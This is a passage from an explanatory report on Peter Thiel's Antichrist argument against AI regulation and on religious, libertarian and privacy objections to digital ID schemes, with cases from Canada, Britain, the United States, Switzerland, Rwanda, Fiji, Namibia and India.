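Some of the sharpest criticism comes from theologians. Farrow, in *Corrupting the Katechon*, argues that "Antichrist or Armageddon?" isn't a biblical dilemma, because in the Bible Armageddon is both the Antichrist's doing and his fate, so a Christian could only answer "both". Farrow asks why Thiel and Wolfe show so little interest in Jesus Christ. He also objects to their use of the *katechon*, the mysterious power that holds back lawlessness in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians, a role he says they give to entrepreneurs. Thiel himself told the Hoover Institution that in the biblical accounts the Antichrist comes first and catastrophe follows anyway. But in that sequence, preventing a world government is also a way to prevent Armageddon, so his "narrow path" between two dangers seems less scriptural.

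Farrow also doubts that technology entrepreneurs are prudent enough to hold back the Antichrist, because he thinks the lust for power itself needs restraining. This is probably where Thiel's argument has its most serious gap, since a company or a single government that built a far more capable AI than anyone else might, without any treaty, gain exactly the unchecked power that Thiel fears. Regulation could be a way to prevent that.

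Thiel also has a financial stake in how AI is regulated. He has invested in dozens of AI companies, and Palantir sells surveillance and data-analysis tools to governments. Lichtenberg calls Thiel's Antichrist "a composite portrait of everyone who would constrain his portfolio", but adds that the theology may well be sincere, since Thiel has thought about these questions for a long time.

A belief that suits Thiel's interests can still be true. Whether a world state would be inescapable doesn't depend on who makes the claim. His interests and reputation matter more where a listener has to rely on his judgement, as with his hunch that slower technology would make politics nastier. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, Lonsdale, a friend of his for almost twenty-five years, asks readers to "consider the source" and cites Thiel's early bets on Facebook and Donald Trump. But a good investment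 record, like a bad motive, is a poor guide to whether someone interprets Revelation correctly.

Palantir is a more embarrassing inconsistency for Thiel, because someone who took his argument seriously might start by objecting to the company. Douthat suggested to him that Palantir's technology could be a tool for the Antichrist, and Thiel conceded in San Francisco that firms like PayPal and Palantir "get partially co-opted".

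Lichtenberg also objects that the argument ends discussion, because nobody can debate the details of a rule in good faith with someone they consider a legionnaire of the Antichrist. Thiel says he wants people to think harder, and offers no formula for resisting the Antichrist. Still, it is hard to see how the label helps anyone think about where to set a reporting threshold.

### Christians who want AI regulated

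Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, a formal letter on church teaching, is about AI. According to Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) runs to 42,000 words, calls for strict regulation and warns of a "risk of dehumanization". *Pope Leo XIV Takes on Silicon Valley* (DiResta, Hale and Patja, 2026) describes it as a letter about dignity, work, truth, war and power, and says it is best read as opposing centralised power rather than technology. On that reading, Leo and Thiel both fear concentrated power but disagree about whether regulation increases or limits it.

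Thiel answered at the Aspen Ideas Festival on 30 June 2026, saying the pope was inadvertently acting as a "Chinese communist agent". He reasoned that American policymakers might listen to the encyclical while China's leaders ignored it, so only the American side of the race would slow down. The National Catholic Reporter records that the audience laughed. Massimo Faggioli, a church historian, told the newspaper that this was a war mentality, in which anyone not working with us must be working for the enemy.

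The argument about China is separate from the one about the Antichrist, and the two are in some tension. If the problem with American rules is that China won't follow them, the obvious remedy is an agreement that binds both countries. But Thiel warns against binding global agreements in his lectures. Anyone who accepts both arguments can support few legal limits on AI, whether domestic or international.

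e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (2026) reports that Father Paolo Benanti, who once advised Pope Francis on AI, rejected the Rome lectures and compared Thiel's plan to a "theological regime change". Benanti wrote an essay asking whether Thiel should be burned at the stake. Thiel wrote in First Things that the heresy was political, a "heresy against the liberal consensus". The Catholic universities first linked to the lectures denied official involvement.

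American evangelicals have also asked for limits on AI. In June 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention, the country's largest Protestant denomination, passed a resolution urging leaders in government and industry to regulate and use AI with great care. In May 2025 Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, two evangelical leaders friendly to President Trump, sent him an open letter that welcomed AI tools for curing disease but warned against building smarter-than-human machines that nobody could control. Neither text proposes a world authority, so a Southern Baptist could agree with both and still share Thiel's fear of one. *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist*, an article sympathetic to Thiel in the evangelical magazine WORLD, argues that people afraid of nuclear power and AI become willing to give up freedom for safety.

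### Has the argument changed anything?

Thiel has found an audience. According to Farrow, the first essay was the second most popular article in First Things in 2025, and the television comedy *South Park* has made fun of his prophecies. Many Americans might be open to his argument, given how many evangelicals think that humanity is living in the end times. But the 2022 Pew survey did not cover AI rules, and people can read the essay or watch the satire without changing their minds about regulation.

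The case that the Antichrist argument has influenced lawmakers rests mostly on Thiel's ties to Vice President JD Vance. Thiel once employed Vance and gave $15 million to a group supporting his 2022 Senate campaign. He also introduced Vance to the ideas of René Girard, a French Catholic thinker who influenced Vance's conversion, according to CNN (2026). These ties give Thiel access to Vance, but they do not show that the argument changed a vote or a bill. Politicians who oppose AI regulation have more ordinary reasons, such as competition with China and the wishes of the industry. Thiel also complained in San Francisco that Vance was "too close to the Pope", which suggests that Vance does not follow him in everything.

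## Privacy and libertarian objections

Thiel's complaint that it has become hard to hide one's money is common among people with no interest in the Antichrist. Civil liberties groups and libertarians oppose identity systems for secular reasons, and they often make five arguments together:

- Linked records make a person's whole life visible.
- Identity systems spread beyond their original purpose.
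- Whoever controls a credential controls access to work, money or speech.
- Collected documents leak.
- People may act and trade without asking permission, whatever the consequences.

An objection is conditional if a better design or law could meet it, and principled if only dropping the requirement would. The argument about permission is principled. The other objections are conditional, but many people who make them doubt that any government would keep to the conditions. Someone who distrusts governments enough will oppose every real scheme while agreeing that an acceptable one is possible in theory.

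### Linked records

Most people's records are scattered. A bank knows what someone earns, a pharmacist knows what medicines they take, and a hotel knows where they slept on Friday. If each of them records the same identifier, someone can combine the records and learn things that no single record reveals, which gives them power over that person.

Jim Harper, who has written on identification for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, says people lose "practical obscurity", the protection that comes from being hard to find out about (Reason, 2025). His 2018 report for Cato counted six American programmes, including the federal standards for driving licences and a system for checking who may work. According to Reason (2018), the report found that together these programmes already amount to a national ID, which American voters have always rejected when given the choice.

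The best example is a digital driving licence that reports back to the agency that issued it. When someone shows a plastic licence in a wine shop, only the customer and the clerk know. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) warned in *Digital Identity Leaders and Privacy Experts Sound the Alarm* that states were building digital licences that notify the government at every use. Its policy analyst Jay Stanley was more careful before a congressional subcommittee in July 2026. He said in *Emerging Fraud Threats and the Evolving Fraud Landscape* (2026) that the international standard behind these licences has contained provisions for such tracking, but that the ACLU could not tell whether the latest version still does because the text is not public. The standard shows that tracking is possible, but not that any of the roughly 20 states with digital licences is doing it.

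The strongest reply is that companies and governments already link records without a digital ID. Advertisers follow people across websites, and the Cato Institute (2026) complains that the US government buys personal data on the open market to avoid needing a warrant. Stopping a digital ID would end neither practice. Stanley answers that today's tracking is far from perfect because people can give each website a different email address or a made-up name. A verified ID, he argues, could make tracking inescapable.

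This objection depends on how the ID is designed. Stanley wants to prevent issuers from seeing where people use their IDs, and shops from using the IDs to recognize returning customers. Cryptography can provide much of this protection.

### Function creep and the slippery slope

An identity system is expensive and controversial to build, but adding another use to it is cheap. Each addition may look reasonable on its own, but the public never gets to decide on all of them together.

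Passengers on domestic flights in the United States have to give their names for security screening. In December 2025 the Identity Project, which campaigns against identity checks, reported signs that the airport security agency was passing booking data to immigration officers, who used it to find passengers to detain and deport. The New York Times confirmed the report ten days later, according to the project's website, Papers, Please! (2026).

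Defenders of identity systems can reply that voters sometimes want new uses, and that a parliament that extends a system openly is doing its job. Governments can also reverse the expansion. Britain abolished its wartime identity card, though only seven years after the war, a delay criticized on the libertarian economics site Econlib.

Many critics go further and predict that a voluntary ID will become compulsory in practice. That is a slippery-slope argument, and it needs an account of how one step would lead to the next. Critics have suggested at least four mechanisms, and each would leave evidence:

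- **Asking becomes easier.** Stanley points out that checking someone's real identity online is now slow and costly, so businesses rarely do it. If it takes one tap, many more will ask. The evidence would be a rise in ID requests from businesses that no law obliges to make them.
- **The alternative gets worse.** Utah's new digital ID law lets people keep a physical licence. However, Stanley (2026), in *Utah Passes Nation's Strongest Digital Identity Bill*, notes that a company may still offer poor service to anyone who refuses the digital version. Longer queues, higher prices or closed counters for those customers would show this happening.
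- **Another rule creates the need.** Big Brother Watch's *No2DigitalID* warns that British restrictions on social media could produce "a de facto mandatory ID regime for the internet". A platform that must keep children out has to check adults too. The thing to measure would be how many ordinary services an adult can still use without any check.
- **A dormant feature gets switched on.** A statement by the ACLU and its allies, which the American Enterprise Institute's AEI page quotes, says that if an ID system can track people, "even inactively, it will eventually be used". An order or software update that activates the tracking would be evidence. The word "will" is too strong, because governments leave plenty of powers unused.

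High take-up alone would not prove that a voluntary digital ID had become compulsory in practice, because people may simply find it convenient. The better test is how much people lose by refusing one. Stanley's best precedent is that no law requires every American to have a credit card or a driving licence, yet life without either is hard. Roberts reports that governments promise a voluntary ID and later make it necessary for banking, travel and health care. The British alcohol checks are too recent to tell whether pubs will start turning away customers with plastic cards.

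To prevent function creep, the ACLU proposes a legal limit on when businesses may demand ID and a right to use paper or plastic ID instead of digital. Many libertarians would dislike the limit because they think a shopkeeper may set the terms of a sale. Critics who object to function creep would therefore accept digital ID under some conditions, but they disagree about which ones. No design can guarantee those conditions, because a later parliament can change the law.

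### The power to shut people out

If people need one credential to work, bank and post online, whoever can cancel it can exclude them from all three. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, objected to the 2025 British plan for this reason and described digital ID as a key that can close doors as well as open them. Stanley calls the worst case "un-personing", where a government takes away political opponents' IDs or cancels them without a fair process.

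Digital identity systems can also exclude people by accident. Britain already uses eVisas, online records of a person's immigration status. EFF says that system failures and internet outages led to people being detained, losing their jobs or becoming homeless.

Supporters of digital ID can reply that governments could already cancel passports and licences, and that courts exist to stop abuse. A law can also make digital credentials hard to revoke. Utah's allows revocation only in a few circumstances, such as when someone obtained the ID by fraud. The ACLU's objection therefore depends on what protections the law includes.

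Even EFF's objection, which sounds more absolute, may depend partly on how an ID is designed. EFF says it would "still strongly oppose any national ID scheme" even if the British government published thorough plans to collect less data, on the grounds that a government ID with a centralised database creates an imbalance of power. An ID without such a database might avoid some of that criticism.

### Canada's frozen bank accounts

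Canada is the most cited case of a democratic government cutting people off from their money. In early 2022, protesters against Covid-19 rules blocked central Ottawa with trucks and closed several border crossings. On 14 February the government invoked the Emergencies Act for the first time.

An economic order told banks, crowdfunding platforms and other financial firms to stop serving any "designated person", defined as anyone directly or indirectly involved in a prohibited protest. The rules covered gatherings that might reasonably be expected to lead to a breach of the peace, and banned giving property to support them. According to the Federal Court of Appeal, the rules applied even to people protesting peacefully on Parliament Hill. The Logic's *We now have the tools to follow the money* (2022) takes its title from a remark by the finance minister, Chrystia Freeland.

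Isabelle Jacques, a finance ministry official, later told the Special Joint Committee on the Declaration of Emergency (2022) that financial firms had frozen about 280 accounts, credit cards and other products. These were worth around 8 million Canadian dollars, including 3.8 million from one payment company. The firms began lifting the freezes on 21 February and had finished by 24 February. Bank representatives told a Canadian House of Commons committee that some accounts stayed frozen under separate court orders.

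The federal police supplied most of the names, using other forces' criminal investigations and information on vehicles in downtown Ottawa. But banks also had to look for designated persons among their own customers. When they asked how, the police told them to "leverage the news" and consult social media. The order gave customers no way to challenge their designation, and it did not exempt joint accounts, so a person could lose access to money because of what their spouse was doing.

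Official judgments of the episode conflict. A public inquiry led by appeal judge Paul Rouleau found in February 2023 that the government had met the threshold for declaring an emergency. Rouleau called the freezes "appropriate" but thought people should have had a clearer way to get their accounts unfrozen, according to *Trudeau met threshold to invoke Emergencies Act, report concludes*, an article in the right-wing outlet The Post Millennial.

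In January 2024, the Federal Court ruled that the government had no legal justification for the emergency, and that freezing the accounts was an unreasonable seizure under section 8 of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms (JURIST's *Federal Court judge rules government lacked authority to invoke Emergencies Act* (2024)).

On 16 January 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal upheld the finding that the emergency was unlawful (*2026 FCA 6*). But it rejected the seizure argument, reasoning that section 8 protects privacy rather than the enjoyment of property, and that a freeze by itself revealed nothing about the customer.

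However, the judges held that the order violated section 8 by requiring banks to share account data with the police on a mere "reason to believe", without a warrant or any means of review. They found that the order had "effectively deputized" the banks, and suggested less intrusive alternatives, such as letting police use the data in prosecutions only with a court's permission.

On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal, and its docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) lists deadlines for written arguments in 2027. The government accuses the lower courts of second-guessing it with hindsight, according to CP24's *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). The Canadian Civil Liberties Association, which won in both lower courts, accepts in its *Emergencies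 Act Case* (2026) that emergency powers are necessary in extreme circumstances.

The appeal ruling is a problem for anyone who hopes privacy law will stop a government from shutting people out. Critics of digital ID warn that people could lose access to their money, and on the judges' reasoning the privacy right does not cover that harm. The judges left open whether a freeze without due process breaks another law, the Canadian Bill of Rights, because the two men in the case whose accounts had been frozen did not raise the point. Protection against being cut off probably has to come from rules about freezing and revocation themselves. It also has to work quickly. The government lifted the freezes within days, but the appeal ruling took almost four years.

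### Would controllable money need a digital ID?

Some opponents say that digital ID would give governments the means to control how people spend their money. They argue that a government cannot block someone's spending unless it knows which money is theirs, and that a universal ID, perhaps combined with a CBDC, would provide that information.

Canada's government was able to block people's spending without a national digital ID or a central bank digital currency, because know-your-customer rules had already made banks identify their account holders. A digital ID alone would not let a government control spending. The government would also need a legal power to block payments, and a bank or payment company that will carry out the order.

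Controls on what money can buy may not require identifying the buyer. For example, a government could issue anonymous vouchers that work only for food. Identity matters when the aim is to stop a particular person from buying something.

A digital ID could still make freezing accounts easier. Canadian banks struggled to work out which customers the order covered, and a number shared by banks, police and the vehicle register would have removed much of the confusion. The government could then have frozen many more accounts in the same eight days, though perhaps with fewer cases of mistaken identity. Econlib describes this as digital ID lowering the "cost of tyranny" for the government, which is more defensible than claiming that controllable money depends on digital ID. Keeping cash may therefore protect people more than stopping an ID scheme would, because people can still spend banknotes when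 their accounts are frozen.

### Leaks

Every identity check can leave behind a copy of a document. Collections of these copies attract thieves, and some organisations will fail to protect them. Victims can change a stolen password, but they cannot change their date of birth or their face.

Big Brother Watch calls a national database "a honeypot for hackers and foreign dictators". It supports this with a YouGov poll it commissioned, in which 63% of the British public did not trust the government to keep their data secure. The poll measures trust, though, and is weak evidence of how secure the data would be. A breach that the US government's personnel office disclosed in 2015 is better evidence. Hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people, including millions of fingerprints.

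However, without digital IDs, businesses such as hotels, landlords and employers usually copy people's passports and keep the scans. A business that could check a digital proof instead might not need to keep anything. A fair comparison would count the leaks under both systems.

This is the easiest of the five arguments to address through design, because systems can collect less data and delete it sooner. But storing data on the user's phone instead of collecting it also has risks. Utah's law requires digital wallets to keep a log of where the owner has shown the ID. Owners can delete the log, but Stanley expects most to keep the default setting, so an abusive partner or a police officer with access to the phone could learn that the owner had visited a divorce lawyer or a church.

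### Critics who would accept a digital ID

Most of these objections are conditional, and some of the critics would accept a digital ID on the right terms. Stanley thinks that with further improvements Utah's digital ID could become the first that "might actually be acceptable" to civil libertarians. The state's law bans the government from tracking where people show their IDs and bars anyone who handles ID data from acting against the holder's interests. But it sets no clear limit on what companies may ask for, and it doesn't let individuals sue over violations.

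Liberty, a British group that helped defeat the identity cards of the 2000s, takes a similar position in *A digital ID could be a good idea. This one isn't* (Cardoso, 2026). Liberty's position contrasts with EFF's opposition to the same British plan, which Big Brother Watch says the new government will scrap.

In *America needs a digital identity strategy*, Wilkinson (2025) argues that a unified American system would protect privacy as well as reduce fraud. The internet identifies machines but has no built-in way to connect people with their accounts. Persona, which republished the article, sells identity checks and so has a commercial interest in its conclusion.

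A conditional critic also has to ask what a scheme would achieve. In his testimony, Stanley disputes the argument that digital identity is needed to prevent fraud. US government auditors estimated about $186 billion in improper payments in 2025, but 82% were overpayments to people or organisations entitled to some money, which better identity checks would not prevent. Such checks might still prevent some of the remaining 18%, so the benefit may be smaller than supporters claim but not zero.

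### Acting without permission

The principled argument against compulsory ID is that peaceful people need nobody's permission to work, trade or speak. On this view, it is wrong to make people satisfy an official before they do these things, even if the official always says yes and keeps no record. The argument therefore does not depend on the risk of hackers, hostile governments or bad software.

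In 1950, a policeman stopped Clarence Willcock in his car and asked for his wartime identity card. Willcock refused to show it, although doing so would have been little trouble. The High Court upheld his conviction but criticised the police for routinely demanding the cards, and the government abolished them in 1952. An audit showing that the card database was perfectly secure would not have answered his objection.

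The strongest reply is that the other party to a trade may reasonably want to know whom they are dealing with. Strangers may also suffer if someone does damage and cannot be found. Libertarians think that wrongdoers should compensate their victims, which is hard to arrange when nobody knows who the wrongdoers are.

A libertarian can answer that police should identify suspects after a crime, with evidence and a warrant, instead of identifying everyone in advance. This works well for burglary but less well when a single act could do more harm than anyone could compensate for. Supporters of checks on powerful AI models think they are dealing with such acts.

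Better privacy protection does little to answer either the permission argument or the strong form of the mark objection. But a libertarian may happily use a voluntary digital ID, while someone who sees it as the mark cannot. A personal exemption could satisfy that believer, but an exempt libertarian would still think the state is wronging everyone else. Libertarians can also carry a compulsory card under protest without fearing for their souls, so they may be less willing than believers to lose a job for refusing one.

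The permission argument, like Thiel's fear of a world state, can apply to a register that lists no people. A libertarian could object to any rule that requires a company to register before it trains a large AI model. This is an inference from the principle, since Willcock and the campaigners against ID cards were defending people rather than companies.

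## National ID schemes: what opposition has changed

Britain has dropped a national identity scheme three times: the wartime card in 1952, Tony Blair's cards in 2010 and Keir Starmer's digital ID in July 2026. In the United States, about half the states opposed the REAL ID Act, a 2005 law on driving licences, yet all of them now issue licences that comply with it, and airports enforce it. Opponents in the two countries used similar arguments, so the arguments alone cannot explain why the outcomes differed.

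### Blair's cards and Starmer's digital ID

Blair's government passed the Identity Cards Act in 2006. The Act created a card and a central register, and ministers intended to make registration compulsory eventually. Only about 15,000 people had bought a card when the next government abolished the scheme. Parliament passed the repeal in December 2010, but officials destroyed the register in early 2011, so some accounts, such as SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026), date the abolition to 2011.

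Starmer announced a digital successor in September 2025. Every employee would have to hold a digital ID to prove their right to work. Reuters' *Next UK prime minister Andy Burnham drops digital ID scheme* (2026) describes the plan as an attempt to tackle illegal migration and counter Reform UK, the right-wing populist party then leading the polls.

Public support seems to have fallen quickly. In July 2025, 58% of people polled by Ipsos favoured identity cards. In September, polls put support for digital ID at between 27% and 38%, according to Computing's *Government backtracks on digital ID*. But the July question was about a physical card, and the 27% came from a different pollster, so the fall may be smaller than it looks.

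The Tony Blair Institute's *What Does the UK Public Think About Digital ID* (2026) resurveyed people from earlier polls and found 43% in favour in March 2026. Following the same people is a better method, but the institute has long promoted digital ID. The result is still a reason not to assume that the loudest opponents represent the whole country.

The petition against the plan collected 2,984,191 signatures, according to UK Parliament's *No to the “implementation” of Digital ID*, a later petition that officials rejected as a duplicate. Because people chose whether to sign, the total shows how many cared enough to object but is weak evidence of what everyone else thinks. The same is true of the submissions of evidence to the Home Affairs Committee, a cross-party group of MPs. Its chair said at a UK Parliament hearing that more than 3,500 had arrived even before Starmer's announcement, and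 that the vast majority of those from individuals strongly opposed a mandatory ID.

Companies that sell identity checks objected for commercial reasons. The government had encouraged them for years to go through a demanding certification process, and now planned to compete with them. Computer Weekly's *Government digital ID launch was a fiasco, report finds* says many in the industry thought the government was recreating something that already existed. All the major opposition parties and, reportedly, several Labour MPs also opposed compulsion.

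In January 2026 the British government dropped its plan to make workers use a digital ID. Employers would still have to check digitally whether someone may work in Britain, but a worker could use another form of proof, such as the chip in a passport.

The government continued with the voluntary version and consulted the public on it from 10 March to 5 May. In the King's Speech in May, which lists the laws a government plans to pass, it announced a Digital Access to Services Bill to give the ID a legal basis. The person who started the rejected petition dates the announcement to 13 May and complains that ministers disregarded the people's wishes.

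The Home Affairs Committee published *Mandatory to manageable* (2026) on 20 May. Its chair called the original plans "nothing short of a fiasco", but the MPs did not want to abandon digital ID. To address the fear of function creep, they proposed a "staircase" in which Parliament would decide on each step, with a debate and a vote required for any significant change to the scheme. Two weeks later, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) also supported a voluntary ID, but complained that its design, cost and scope were uncertain.

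On 18 July a spokesperson for Andy Burnham, who was about to replace Starmer as prime minister, announced that Burnham would scrap the scheme, which made both committees' advice irrelevant.

### Opposition, cost or a new prime minister?

Campaigners count the outcome as their victory. They are probably right about the January decision to make the scheme voluntary, because the backlash is by far the best explanation for it. There had been no change of prime minister. The official budget forecaster had estimated in November that the scheme would cost £1.8 billion over three years, but saving money is an unlikely reason for making it voluntary, since the government still had to build it.

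The July decision is harder to explain. Burnham's spokesperson said the time and resources would go "where it's most needed, such as helping with the cost of living". But the cost estimate was eight months old by then, and Starmer's government had announced a bill after it came out. The difference in July was that Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister.

Burnham does not seem to oppose identity cards on principle. As a Home Office minister in 2006, he was responsible for much of the early work on Blair's cards, according to *Burnham’s move to scrap UK’s digital ID plans earns cheers and criticism* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted in the Dominican Republic Post. Opposition most likely influenced him indirectly, by making digital ID something a new leader could drop with little political damage. An equally expensive but popular scheme would have been harder to cut.

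It is also unclear how much money the decision freed. SC Media reports that the new government promised to use the savings to lower electricity bills, but that there were questions about whether the scheme had ever been fully funded.

ID systems can also fail without public protest. GOV.UK Verify, an earlier government login system, missed all of its original performance targets, and people struggled to sign up, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Digital ID*. Some ID schemes that protest seems to have defeated may have failed for the same reasons as other large government computer projects.

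Each of the three British schemes ended within a year of a new prime minister taking office. Opposition seems to have kept the schemes in dispute until someone came to power with a reason to end them.

### What continued in Britain

Burnham cancelled a government credential, but most of the digital identity system around it survived. His office said employers must still check everyone's right to work and can already do so digitally (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme*, 2026). Twelve million people have signed up to GOV.UK One Login, an account for using public services online. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, presumes the government will keep rolling out GOV.UK Wallet, an app for official documents. An article from Bangor University says all government agencies are supposed to offer digital copies of their documents through the app by 2027.

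Private companies also continue to verify people's identities. In September, *UK lawmakers grapple with divide between working digital ID sector, future plans* (Burt, 2026) described certified private verification as close to becoming mandatory. The digital age checks in pubs and shops began the same month.

Opponents who feared a single government credential therefore got what they wanted, but people without a passport or a smartphone may still struggle with digital checks, whoever runs them. Elizabeth Anderson of the Digital Poverty Alliance, a charity, welcomed Burnham's decision because an estimated 19 million British adults lack the devices, connection or skills to use online services properly.

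Alan Miller of the campaign group Together warned that other government systems could still grow into a "de facto digital ID". Big Brother Watch wants a law that forbids businesses from demanding digital proof of age without offering a reasonable alternative. The group accuses the government of waiting to act until people are locked out.

Britain and the European Union are also discussing digital identity. Their leaders met in Brussels on 20 November 2026 and issued the *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (Council of the European Union, 2026). They plan a "digital partnership" for 2027 that could cover digital wallets and trust services, the electronic signatures and certificates that let one party rely on another's documents. Shepherd (2026) notes in *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* that the details are still open. If the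 two sides agreed to accept each other's wallets, British digital credentials would become more useful without a new national scheme for people to campaign against.

Private schemes do fail, however. In June 2026 the British property industry scrapped its own plan for a digital identity scheme over concerns about government policy and a lack of consumer benefits (Glick, 2026, *Property sector plans for digital ID collapse over government policy concerns*).

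### REAL ID in the United States

Congress passed the REAL ID Act in May 2005 as part of a spending bill that also paid for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The act was a response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, whose hijackers had obtained American driving licences and ID cards. It set standards for the licences that states already issued instead of creating a new card. Applicants must prove their identity, date of birth, address, Social Security number and lawful status, and states must give one another electronic access to their records.

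A state could ignore these standards, but its residents would then bear the consequences, because federal agencies would refuse their licences at airport security and at federal buildings.

Maine's legislature passed the first resolution against the REAL ID Act in January 2007. Within about two years, roughly half the states had passed resolutions or laws against it, and some forbade their own officials to comply. Civil libertarians thought the act would create a national ID, and some Christians saw it as a step towards the mark of the beast. State governments also had a financial motive, because their national associations had estimated that the act would cost them more than $11 billion over five years, and Congress had provided very little of it.

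The federal government avoided a confrontation. When Montana wrote in 2008 that it would not comply, the Department of Homeland Security treated the letter as a request for more time and granted it. The department also relaxed the rules to make compliance cheaper. It repeatedly postponed the original deadline of May 2008, though the later postponements were due more to the pandemic and queues at licensing offices than to resistance.

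Most of the resisting states gave in once their residents risked being unable to use their licences at airports. In January 2016 the department announced that, from early 2018, airports would stop accepting licences from states that neither complied nor had an extension. Missouri and Montana, two of the most determined opponents, changed their laws in 2017 to let residents choose a compliant licence. By the autumn of 2020 all fifty states were issuing compliant licences.

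Airports began enforcing the REAL ID Act on 7 May 2025, seventeen years after the original deadline. Travellers can show a passport instead of a REAL ID, and many states still offer an ordinary licence that doesn't meet the act's standards. Since February 2026, travellers without acceptable ID have had to pay $45 for a separate identity check, which covers ten days of travel. An American who refuses a REAL ID can still drive, and can still fly with more trouble and expense.

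Opponents of REAL ID won a long delay, cheaper rules and the right to a non-compliant licence. These were real gains, especially for people who never fly. But the opponents did not stop the federal government from setting the standard for the document most American adults carry.

### Two Swiss votes

The Swiss case is closer to an experiment, because citizens voted on two versions of a voluntary electronic identity (e-ID) within five years. Under the first law, private companies would have issued the e-ID and run the logins, while the federal police confirmed people's details. Opponents, including the Social Democrats and digital rights campaigners, argued that the state should verify people's identities, and that companies would learn too much about where people used their e-ID. On 7 March 2021, 64.4% of voters rejected the law.

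Three days later, members of every group in parliament asked for a state-issued version. Under the new law, the government issues the e-ID free of charge, the credential is stored on the holder's phone, and a shop can ask for proof of age alone. The Social Democrats supported it this time. The Federal Democratic Union, a small conservative Christian party, was among those who forced a second referendum.

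Switzerland's new e-ID law passed in a referendum on 28 September 2025 with 50.4% of the vote, a margin of about 21,000 votes. Two days earlier, Keir Starmer had announced his plan for a digital ID in Britain.

Support rose by almost fifteen percentage points between the votes. The redesign probably explains much of the increase, since it addressed the main complaint of 2021 and won over a large party. The pandemic had meanwhile made some voters more suspicious of digital passes, so the redesign alone may have raised support by more than fifteen points. Nearly half of voters still rejected a free, voluntary e-ID with strong privacy protection, some perhaps because they doubted it would stay voluntary.

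The Swiss result also makes it harder to settle the British argument over who should issue digital ID. Swiss voters rejected private issuers and then accepted the state as issuer, while the British government dropped its state ID and left the job to private companies. Governments evidently can't infer from people's concern for privacy whether they will trust the state or a private company.

### Where the religious objection was prominent

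Christian fears about the mark of the beast were a small part of the British and Swiss debates. They have been much more visible in Rwanda, Fiji, Namibia and the Indian state of Mizoram, but there is little evidence that they changed the schemes there.

Rwanda is replacing its identity cards with a biometric digital ID and has set a 2027 deadline for completing the change. The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, interviewed Joseph Twahirwa, a 48-year-old from Kayonza District, who said the fingerprints and iris scans seemed like "things unfolding before our eyes" and that he was not convinced it was just technology. Officials told the paper that they often meet such concerns in the capital, the south and the east. More than 4.4 million people had registered, in a country of about 14 million. The figure doesn't show why the others hadn't registered, and many may not have had their turn yet.

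One man in Ruhango District was arrested after telling others that the registration fulfilled biblical prophecy. A senior official said the man was "later educated on the matter". Such an arrest gives other believers a reason to keep quiet, so a lack of public protest in Rwanda is poor evidence that few people object. Christine Katiyi Banda, a pastor in Kigali, took a gentler approach. She explained the Roman background of Revelation and urged people to register.

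Fiji was still consulting on its scheme when the objection came up in April 2026. The Cabinet had approved a national digital ID in June 2024, with a rollout planned for 2025 to 2030. Fiji Sun's *National ID system not ‘mark of the beast’* (2026) reports that Esala Masitabua, the deputy governor of the central bank, told a meeting in Lautoka that he could not see the link with Revelation 13. He said that God had made everyone's fingerprints different and that the system would use this to improve services.

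This answer is friendly, but it does not address the verse about buying and selling. A central bank may also be poorly placed to give it, because it is helping to lead the ID project and is in charge of money. Another speaker, Sekove Bainivanua of a local ex-servicemen's association, told the meeting that "we are seeing the fulfilment of prophecy" and supported the ID anyway. His support shows that a Christian can believe a technology belongs to the end times and still accept it.

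In July 2026, Namibia's government dismissed similar fears about its new electronic identity cards, saying that the chip used the same technology as bank cards and electronic passports (Josef, 2026, *Govt dismisses 'mark of the beast' conspiracies over e-IDs*). That may reassure people who think the chip is a strange new technology, but it will not help those who already worry about bank cards. The evidence for both Fiji and Namibia consists of officials' rebuttals, which show that the objection was common enough to need an answer but not how many people would refuse a card.

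India's Aadhaar scheme gives each resident a twelve-digit number linked to their fingerprints and iris scans. Some Christian groups in Mizoram, a state where nearly nine in ten people are Christian, refused to enrol because they associated the number with the mark of the beast. Their refusal did not stop the scheme, which has issued more than 1.3 billion numbers across India. Enrolment totals do not separate these believers from people who stayed out for other reasons, so the size of their effect on enrolment is unknown.

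Retired judge K. S. Puttaswamy and others brought the privacy case that led to the main limits on Aadhaar. In 2018 India's Supreme Court upheld its use for welfare payments and income tax but ruled that people did not need it to open a bank account or get a phone connection. Religious objectors in Mizoram also benefited from the ruling, though they had not won their argument about the Book of Revelation.

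### Which schemes were vulnerable

The British, American and Swiss schemes differed in ways that help to explain what happened to them.

| Scheme | Compulsory? | Where the records would be | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blair's identity cards | Eventually | New central register | Abolished in 2010 |
| Starmer's first plan | Yes, to get a job | Critics feared a central database | Became voluntary after four months |
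| Starmer's second plan | No | No central database, the government said | Scrapped in July 2026 |
| REAL ID | Not for driving, but refusing makes flying harder | Linked state licensing records | In force, seventeen years late |
| Swiss e-ID, 2021 | No | Private issuers, using federal police data | Voters rejected it |
| Swiss e-ID, 2025 | No | Credential on the holder's phone | Voters narrowly accepted it |

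Compulsion did the most obvious damage in Britain. The Bangor University article argues that Starmer's plan failed because of the word "mandatory", and that starting with a voluntary ID might have saved it. But Swiss voters rejected a voluntary scheme by a wide margin in 2021, which makes that less certain. People also need a reason to want a voluntary ID. The National Audit Office's *Managing digital identity* finds that, outside countries with a history of mandatory ID, digital identity succeeds when people find it useful in everyday life.

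People also feared a central database. In a November 2025 Survation poll in Britain, the main concerns about digital ID included large data breaches and the government's handling of personal data. But Starmer's second plan failed even though it promised not to use a central database. Its consultation document also raised the idea of a universal identifier for each person, which could link separate records almost as well as a single database. The case against databases is therefore stronger as an argument about privacy than as an explanation of which schemes failed.

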